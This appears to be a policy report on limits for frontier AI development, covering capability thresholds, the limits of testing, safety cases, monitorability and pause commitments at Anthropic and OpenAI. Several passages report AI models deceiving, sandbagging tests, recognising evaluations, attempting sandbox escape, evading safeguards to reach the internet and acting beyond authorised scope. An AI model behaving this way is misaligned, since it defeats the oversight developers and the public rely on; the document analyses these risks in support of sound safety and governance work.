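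A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, because developers can get the same abilities from less computing. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold in the American rules to be lowered to 10²⁵. In this example, the lower threshold would cover new models with the same ability for only about two more years.

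Developers also use much of their computing power outside the final training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy spending on experiments to find better training methods. It also reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model to date, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements to training methods. A legal threshold based on the size of a training run could therefore cover a large, inefficient model and miss a smaller one that is just as capable.

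The size of a training run is still a reasonable way to decide which companies must report to a regulator, provided the regulator can lower the threshold without a new law. It is much less suitable for deciding which models to stop. A cap on a company's total research computing, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, is less affected by this problem because it also counts experiments. Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

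### A limit that uses several measures

Log-perplexity would work better as a trigger for further tests than as the limit itself. Outside auditors could measure every new pretrained model's log-perplexity per character on the same secret text, and check for hidden ability by giving the model a fixed amount of extra training. If a model reached a set score, its developer would have to test it for dangerous capabilities before using it internally. The limit would depend on those tests and on a broad capability index measured after later training.

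With OpenAI's older models, a log-perplexity trigger of 0.89 and an index limit of 145 would have sent GPT-4.5 for tests and stopped o3. Because o3 exceeds the index limit without reaching the trigger, the index has to apply to every model. It is easy to choose two numbers that sort four models correctly when the scores are already known, so developers would have to fix the numbers, the list of benchmarks, the test software and the rules for handling cheating before they measured the next model. They would also need a procedure for replacing benchmarks that models have mastered.

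Kaplan's counter-proposal similarly combines measures. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI speeds up AI research and how much of the work people still oversee. Embedded evaluators would have a waiting period in which to test unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported figures for AI's share of the company's research, the oversight of its agents and its use of computing power. These figures are useful for deciding whether to slow down, but they describe a company more than a model, and a developer could change its share of AI-led research by reclassifying jobs.

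Any of these measures would have to cover models the public cannot use. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Competitors also need to trust each other's measurements. METR's researchers had extensive access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, so an evaluator with similar access could certify that a company was below a limit. Rivals would have to accept that judgement without seeing most of the evidence. Loss has an advantage here because OpenAI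 and Anthropic have both published their loss figures. But they did so before any limit depended on those figures, and a company close to a limit would have more reason to dispute how an auditor measured its loss.

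## Whether safety can be demonstrated for a general-purpose system

If auditors agree that a model has reached a capability threshold, its developer must show that the safeguards are adequate. Testers know roughly how to demonstrate the safety of a car's brakes or a program that checks moles for cancer, but this is much harder for a model that writes code, gives medical advice and operates other software. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned. He argued in The Atlantic that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

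### What a clean test leaves open

The hospital's trial of the mole program worked because next year's patients will have moles much like this year's. Nobody can collect a similar sample of what people will ask a general-purpose model to do, because there is no complete list of its uses. The uses also change after testing, for example when a shop connects the model to its payment system and creates tasks that the testers could not have included.

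A model learns to behave well in the situations its developer trains it on, and has to extend that behaviour to new ones. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls this problem of generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of when a model will generalize in this way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not try to manipulate people, but they ignored other limits that were in the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other situations. A tester who checked only for manipulation would have missed this.

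Models also acquire abilities that nobody thought to test. According to Pachocki, current methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. This is mildly reassuring because testers can track the fastest-growing skills, but a slower-growing skill can still become dangerous without anyone noticing.

Even when testers know what to look for, failing to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. A tester who gets a model to break into a server has shown that it can, but one who fails may have used the wrong instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the tools can matter. Models have also deliberately done badly on tests after working out that a high score would prevent their deployment, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). Testers can reduce this doubt by giving the model better tools and more training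 than an attacker could afford, but they have to guess what attackers will be able to afford next year.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, matters more in some tests than in others. Suppose a model does something forbidden in one real task out of 1,000, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a random half of the tests, testers will see one failure in 2,000 and underestimate the danger by a factor of two, which they could correct for. But if the half it recognizes includes every test that offers a chance to steal a password or escape, testers will see no failures. The finding that Astra recognized about half its tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tests those were.

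Training can make a good test less informative. When testers find a fault, the developer trains the model until the fault disappears from the test, but the model may only have learned to recognize the test. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem with the model's written reasoning by rewarding good results without grading the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. If a grader punished bad plans in the reasoning, the model could stop writing them down and still carry them out.

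### Three hundred thousand clean trials

Testers would need a great many trials even if they could pick tasks at random from real use, the model could not detect a test, and they judged every result correctly.

If the model fails in a proportion *p* of tasks, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

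(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table shows how many failure-free trials are needed to lower the bound to various rates, and how many failures per day each rate would allow if people gave the model 10 million tasks a day.

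| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures at 10 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 100 days |

If a person needs five minutes to check each result, checking 300,000 trials takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A developer would presumably use another AI model as the judge. If that model detects only half of all failures, the developer needs 600,000 trials with no detected failures to support the same conclusion. A single failure raises the requirement from 300,000 trials to about 470,000, even if the judge detects every failure.

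Whether 100 failures a day are tolerable depends on whether they are badly formatted spreadsheets, which are a nuisance, or attacks on other companies, which would be a national emergency. Serious failures may be too rare to count, so testers could also count unsuccessful attempts. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox (the closed computer environment meant to contain it) in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, 300,000 runs would include 4,500 attempts. The figure may not apply to ordinary work, where a model has less reason to try, but it is far too high for anyone to cite a clean record as evidence of safety.

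A new version of a model also needs new trials. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, but even a perfect record for that model would have been poor evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

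### When failures are not independent

The 3/*n* calculation works only if each trial adds new information and has the same chance of failure as a real task. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and reword each one a thousand times. If the rewording never changes what the model does, the 300,000 tests count as only 300 trials and can show only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Adversarial users make the problem worse because they look for failures. Suppose one strangely worded request in 50 million gets the model to explain how to make a pathogen. Testers who try 300,000 random requests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker whose program tries a million requests a day will find one in about 50 days on average. The attacker can then reuse that request and share it with others, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

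If the model itself is adversarial, the number of trials may not matter. A model that misbehaves only when it has access to real bank accounts will pass three billion tests with fake ones. This could happen without an elaborate plan on the model's part, if training left it with a bad habit that appears only under some condition missing from the tests.

Copies of one model can also fail together, because they may make the same mistake when given the same instructions and because agents can influence each other. Hundreds of agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that uses one copy to supervise another therefore gets less protection than it would if the copies failed independently.

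Developers can red-team a model by asking skilled people to attack it. If ten experts with full access spend three months trying to make the model misbehave without succeeding, that is valuable evidence of safety. But nobody can convert this evidence into a failure rate, so anyone who relies on it to argue that the model is safe has to explain why it is enough.

### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

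A safety case can set out that explanation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. A safety case contains a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims. Together they can serve as a small safety case that OpenAI's staff can use a model internally without it undermining their work. The table adds typical evidence for each claim and a way that evidence could mislead.

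| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of what earned rewards | Reviewers overlooked a reward for cheating |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | Results from people who tried to provoke it | The model recognized the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs and warnings from monitors | The monitors missed an attempt |
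| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials in which testers plant subversive reasoning | Real subversion may require no written reasoning |

The argument is that a model with no incentive to undermine its developers, and no record of doing so under provocation or in months of ordinary work, probably won't start, and that its reasoning will reveal it if it does.

The weakest step is the claim that monitors can detect subversive reasoning, because the clean record in internal use is only good evidence if they can. Suppose the staff initially think there is a 10% chance that the model is subversive and would have made an attempt by now. If monitors would have caught the attempt 90% of the time, the lack of any warning reduces that chance to about 1%. If they would have caught it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%. The detection claim and the clean record therefore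 aren't independent support for the conclusion, since doubts about the first also weaken the second. The case also needs to show that somebody could stop the model in time after a plan is detected.

Apollo's six assessors will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports, which will include the questions they could not assess. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and the assessors can explain how any removals affect their conclusions. Outsiders will therefore have to trust some evidence they cannot see, but they should be able to tell roughly which conclusions rely on it.

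### What OpenAI would require before training continues

OpenAI proposed safety cases in September 2026, a week after the incident that led it to pause training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

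The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main technical requirements:

- The developer checks training data by hand and with AI agents, so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating.
- It tracks how often the model recognizes tests, and sets levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders cannot see the model's reasoning.
- The developer uses versions of the model from the current run to attack its sandboxes, and closes any gaps they find.
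- A live monitor detects nearly all misaligned actions, alerts someone on call, and automatically pauses the run before it causes harm.
- The developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

OpenAI also wants staff to write down in advance how a run might go wrong, and wants senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to approve it.

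The limit on test recognition is probably the best idea in the list, because it makes an unreliable test a reason to stop. If the limit were 10%, a developer would have to hold back a model that recognized half its tests. The developer might then be tempted to train the model to stop mentioning when it recognizes a test. That would improve the score but make the tests less reliable, so whoever measures recognition should keep the results from being used in training.

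All the approvers work for the company. thezvi would add the board and some ordinary technical staff to them. He also worries that a list of remaining risks will omit the ones nobody thought of. He thinks the proposals are much better than current practice, but does not think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. During training, it keeps frontier models off the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. This test is demanding if the models use their full abilities, but a model with the goal of escaping later could find a gap and not report it.

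OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less sure of a model's alignment at that stage. Once the model has access to real systems, safety depends more on its alignment. A safety case is therefore hardest to write when the model becomes useful. An engineer can check that a computer has no network connection without knowing anything about the model's goals, but an assistant that answers its user's email needs a network connection.

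### Would anyone refuse a bad safety case?

In his essay of 30 November, Westover opposes relying on safety cases to control the speed of AI development. He thinks that even if auditors had a magic box for correctly determining whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, they would act too late and overlook the theft of research. He also argues that a company's promise to stop later would reassure other countries less than slowing down now, and that an unexpected halt might leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement. The company would also have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, such as hacking exercises, so the public could know less about what AI can do.

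No such box exists, and Westover doesn't think anyone knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, "even in theory". He expects auditors to fall back on loose judgements that companies can dispute, and to treat some companies better than others. An assessment may find no clear evidence of danger even when the danger is high, so he also expects auditors to give in to pressure and approve models they do not understand.

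In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes how this happened in finance. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the top rating lost customers immediately, while any penalty for an inflated rating was years away and never large enough to threaten the firm. Scholl fears the same result if AI companies choose and pay their own auditors.

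Supporters of safety cases can answer the complaint about timing by requiring the cases earlier. Westover criticizes a rule about deployment, whereas OpenAI's guidelines apply before training continues. A safety case could also include a claim about security, as Amodei's fifth principle would require. This requirement would address most of the danger from a stolen model, but it would work less well against stolen research, because a company may discover a better training method long before it has a model to assess.

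Pachocki has the best answer to the claim that nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case. He wants researchers to build safety cases step by step as models improve, because advances in safety have often depended on advances in AI. For example, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned in writing. If he is right, people who stop development now may never learn how to write the case they are waiting for. But he concedes that alignment may not improve faster than intelligence, and says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

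A strict auditor would not need to know in advance what a good safety case looks like. If a company failed to make one, the auditor would refuse approval, and the company would have to stop until it could. 80,000 Hours likes this feature of safety checkpoints, because the delay lasts only as long as the problem does, but concludes that today's tests are not good enough. Westover lists the risk of stopping for too long as a smaller objection. The same rule is unlikely both to approve systems too easily and to stop development indefinitely, so most of this disagreement is about how strict auditors will be.

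OpenAI says international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Written standards would make favouritism easier to spot, but standards the companies write themselves may be easy to meet. A government could do more about the problem Scholl describes by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a common levy. Outsiders can do little with a certificate alone, so publishing as much of each safety case as possible would also help by letting them challenge specific steps.

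Safety cases already seem useful for models that developers can confine, where most of the argument is about physical and network security. For models that may be able to escape confinement, Westover's argument is stronger. He would first restrict the use of AI in AI research, for example by barring models less than six months old from it, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime, which would still allow for safety cases later.

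### Monitorability as a criterion

OpenAI wants to base the conditions for passing its first threshold on monitorability. This is a more practical criterion than "safe", because testers can plant misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch.

According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki has suggested a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning as one possible milestone. He has not said how to measure it.

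A measurable criterion for monitoring would have to include the rate of false alarms. Suppose a model carries out 10 million tasks a day, 100 of them involve serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 95 of those. If the monitor also wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks, reviewers will receive about 100,000 alarms a day, of which only about one in a thousand will be real, and they will soon stop paying attention. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, they will receive about 1,100 alarms a day, of which about one in 12 will be real. A large company could probably handle that many.

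The criterion should also separate misbehaviour that appears in the model's written reasoning from misbehaviour that does not. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the first kind and 30% of the second. If a model writes down nine out of ten of its bad plans, the monitor catches 92% overall. If the next model writes down only half, the same monitor catches 64.5%, and an auditor who retested only the monitor would miss the drop.

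Because of sampling error, a monitor that catches 190 out of 200 planted cases, missing 5%, could plausibly have a true miss rate as high as 8%. A cautious rule would require the monitor to meet the limit even at the highest plausible miss rate, which gives developers a reason to run larger tests. Developers would also have to use new cases for each model, including some in which the model is instructed to hide what it is doing.

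Planted cases are an imperfect substitute for natural misbehaviour, because a model that cheats at a tester's request may reason about it more openly than one that cheats for its own purposes. Testers can partly check this by looking for natural misbehaviour in records of real work, but they will mostly find the cases that somebody noticed.

In 2026, reading models' reasoning and testing their behaviour both seemed to be getting less reliable. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could depend less and less on reading its models' reasoning. The models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and software. OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of pressure. The models have also become better at controlling their reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. They often recognize when they are being tested.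 These trends are worse together, because a model's written reasoning is one of the main places where testers can see that it has recognized a test. If the model stops writing such thoughts down, recognition may appear to fall while it is rising.

Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity can supplement the written reasoning. He does not consider the problems insurmountable, but expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter calling on the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI disputed their account of the dismissals but agreed that preserving this ability needs an industry-wide commitment, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Such a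 commitment is probably necessary, because a developer that gives up readable reasoning for a faster or cheaper model could win its competitors' customers.

A monitorable model can still do harm. If an agent can delete a hospital's records in two seconds and the monitor takes ten to raise the alarm, the alarm comes too late. Criteria therefore need to combine a minimum level of monitorability with limits on how often the model misbehaves and how long the developer takes to stop it.

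### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Somebody still has to decide how many missed cases are too many. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized" and leaves that judgement to the company's leaders, with oversight from a board committee. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes such policies as protocols for keeping risks at "an acceptable level". Amodei uses the phrase "very small".

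The US government has so far left the decision to companies. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. The agencies recommend that organizations start or resume training only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

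OpenAI has put numbers on the size of severe harm but not on its acceptable probability. No leading developer appears to have published such a limit for catastrophe. The best-known figures come from outside these companies. The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% existential risk per month would allow about 11% per year. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty's example limit for loss of control is 0.002% per year, which is more than 5,000 times stricter. Both groups want AI to slow down, so a difference in enthusiasm for AI doesn't fully explain the gap. The AI Futures Project may have chosen a limit it thought companies could meet, whereas the treaty's limit was borrowed from nuclear reactors.

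Developers have a good reason not to publish the risk as a probability, since nobody can measure it and a precise figure would look more scientific than it was. They may also worry that the figure would be used against them in court. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it publishes a figure. It could at least publish limits on things it can measure, such as how often a model tries to escape, what share of planted misbehaviour monitors miss, and how many tests the model recognizes as tests.

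The people an accident would harm mostly have no say in the company's decision. thezvi would tolerate some expected damage from training if it was well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI actually paid. He treats damage that could exceed that limit differently, because a company cannot compensate people for a catastrophe larger than its assets. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party, who would then have largely decided how much risk was acceptable.

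In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants to work with Congress on mandatory safety regulation based on capability. Congress has a better claim than a company's leaders to decide what risks the public should bear, but it has little of the expertise needed to turn that decision into a test. It could set a limit for each kind of risk and let an agency work out how to measure it, as long as the agency could not quietly change the limit when a popular model failed.

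## Whether developers keep to criteria that cost them something

Companies have been publishing limits on their own AI development since 2023, and some of those limits have become expensive to keep. In 2026 developers stopped or delayed work several times, though usually for reasons that weren't in any written threshold. That year Anthropic also withdrew the best-known promise to stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

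The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out what the company would do if a model needed better protection than it could yet provide. The third of the policy's AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, included a standard for guarding a model against theft. If Anthropic could not meet that standard in time and the next model in pretraining proved at least as capable, it would "pause training" until it had implemented the standard. In an extreme case, it would delete the model's weights, the internal numbers that make the model work.

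Under the policy, Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was safely below it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version still matches dangerous abilities with safeguards, but it presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

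An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic will still delay. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, until it is at least as safe as they are.

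No promise covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is when developers are most tempted to hurry. That case is also the most likely one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. METR found that AI help had nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models were improving. This does not prove that the company has reached the threshold, because the baselines may differ. But the threshold is no longer remote, so the wording of the appendix may soon matter.

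### The reasons for withdrawing it

In the post that introduced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but those results were unclear too, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

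The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and probably requiring help from national security agencies.

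Competition was behind all three. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

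The ambiguity is real, but it is a weak reason for dropping the promise. The old policy already required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, and Anthropic had done so. Anthropic says the uncertainty mainly weakened its case for asking other companies to act.

The third reason is better. A promise that a company cannot keep is worth little, and Anthropic admitted the difficulty when it could have hidden it by defining its later safety levels so that it would easily meet them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the company did not lower any protections already in place.

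Competition was not new in 2026, however. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and pointed out that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original policy if it had intended one all along. I think that is right. People had relied on the pledge because it did not depend on what OpenAI or Google did.

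Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave a more general defence of changing such documents. He compared early commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He argued that waiting for mature science could take decades. He wanted critics to worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

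This advice is good for measures and thresholds, because the first attempt at them will probably be wrong. It is less convincing for what happens when a model fails. Anthropic could have replaced every biology test in its policy and still kept its promise to stop when a model failed the new ones.

It is hard to tell whether the company's smaller changes improved its criteria or weakened them. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin after finding that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. In May 2025, the month it first put the ASL-3 security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by employees with sophisticated inside access.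 It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the danger from weapons came mainly from many people using an unguarded one.

Each explanation is plausible, but all three changes moved the requirement closer to what Anthropic could already do. Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its public mission, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the competitor appendix.

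### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI added an exception to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would already have increased the danger to the public, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm.

80,000 Hours bluntly paraphrases OpenAI's rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out the conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the situation had really changed, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

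The two companies' exceptions could also reinforce each other. Suppose a third developer releases a model that can break into company networks, with few safeguards against misuse. OpenAI would then be allowed to relax its requirements, as long as it stayed slightly safer than that developer. If it did, Anthropic would have two competitors that cannot make a strong case for safety, and its promise to match careful competitors would no longer apply. Its appendix would require it to delay only if it had a significant lead. All three companies could end up with weaker safeguards without any of them breaking a commitment.

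### Six times that work stopped

Promises are only part of the record. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in at least six cases.

| What the company held back | What led to it | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some work on Astra, August | A written threshold | The work had to meet a tougher security standard |
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run, August | The attack on Hugging Face, concern about Astra, and a broader tightening | None reported |
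| OpenAI: Astra's strongest cyber abilities, September | A written threshold | Stronger safeguards, which OpenAI judged |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, September | An incident | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Judgement after internal tests | None reported |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November to January | Judgement | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

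The written threshold in the table is the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August, OpenAI said that on current evidence it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already paused activities that fell short of its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, encrypted model weights and restricted network access. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and said that Astra was its first model at that level. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

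The Astra case is the best evidence that a written threshold can restrain a developer. OpenAI acted on only the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold, even though a valuable product was nearly ready. The threshold also concerned a specific ability that testers could demonstrate.

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, so the company had to work out what to require while the model was on hold. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

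OpenAI described the new safeguards as tougher, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. So a company that rewrites its rules in the middle of a test may well make them stricter. But by then it also knows what its model can pass, and outsiders have no earlier requirement to compare the new one with.

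According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released Astra even though its outside testers could not tell whether it was safe, and called it the "most intelligent and aligned model" in the world. Uncertainty about Astra's hacking ability had been enough to trigger restrictions under the cyber threshold, but the release went ahead despite uncertainty about its alignment. A rule like Anthropic's old one, which counted an inconclusive test as a failure, would have made a difference only if it covered alignment as well as dangerous abilities.

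### Stops that no threshold required

OpenAI said that its August changes were part of a wider tightening, not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack. The cause of the September pause was clearer. An internal model had gotten around its safeguards and reached the internet. The pause involved no numerical threshold. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, a condition that only OpenAI could assess. The company's later guidelines on safety cases came closer to a usable condition, but it issued them after the problems had started.

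OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was in one respect more impressive, because nobody outside the company had been harmed. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a release planned for October, but it lost less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers had hardly begun to use it.

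Anthropic postponed a training run although no threshold or incident had prompted it to. Lotz reports that Amodei described the decision as proactive. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The company decides when the work on security and alignment is good enough. The blog also found the delay in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, filed on 26 October, five weeks before the same decision appeared in an essay about responsible development. In the prospectus, the company told investors that it had chosen to wait "for more than a month" to protect its weights.

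These complaints about verification are fair, but they don't show that the delay was fake. The blog's author doesn't think it was, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The early disclosure helps Anthropic's case a little, because the company had already told investors, under legal penalty for false statements, what it later told everyone else.

It is harder to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland used a model to estimate the effect on dangerous capabilities at two or three days. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had also released new models on 9 November. Its earlier decision to hold back a model called Mythos from February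 to June probably hurt it more. Amodei said in October that this decision had likely used up much of a lead of several months.

Competitors did not wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Pausing may also become a greater disadvantage. 80,000 Hours reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do about three days of work for every day a human researcher works. If AI eventually does all the research, a company that pauses for a month could fall several months behind a competitor that continues.

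The six cases show that managers will sometimes stop without being forced to. They are a biased sample, though, because outsiders mostly learn of a stop when the company announces it and never learn when managers decide to carry on. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. A written criterion would let outsiders at least ask why a company had not stopped when its own rule required it to.

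### How much the frameworks promise

Most frameworks make it difficult to ask whether developers keep to criteria that put them at a disadvantage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how a company finds risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions. For each company and criterion, the paper gives a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

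Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may promise more or less care than they take in practice. The scoring also involved judgement, and aviation had decades to develop the practices that the researchers used as a benchmark.

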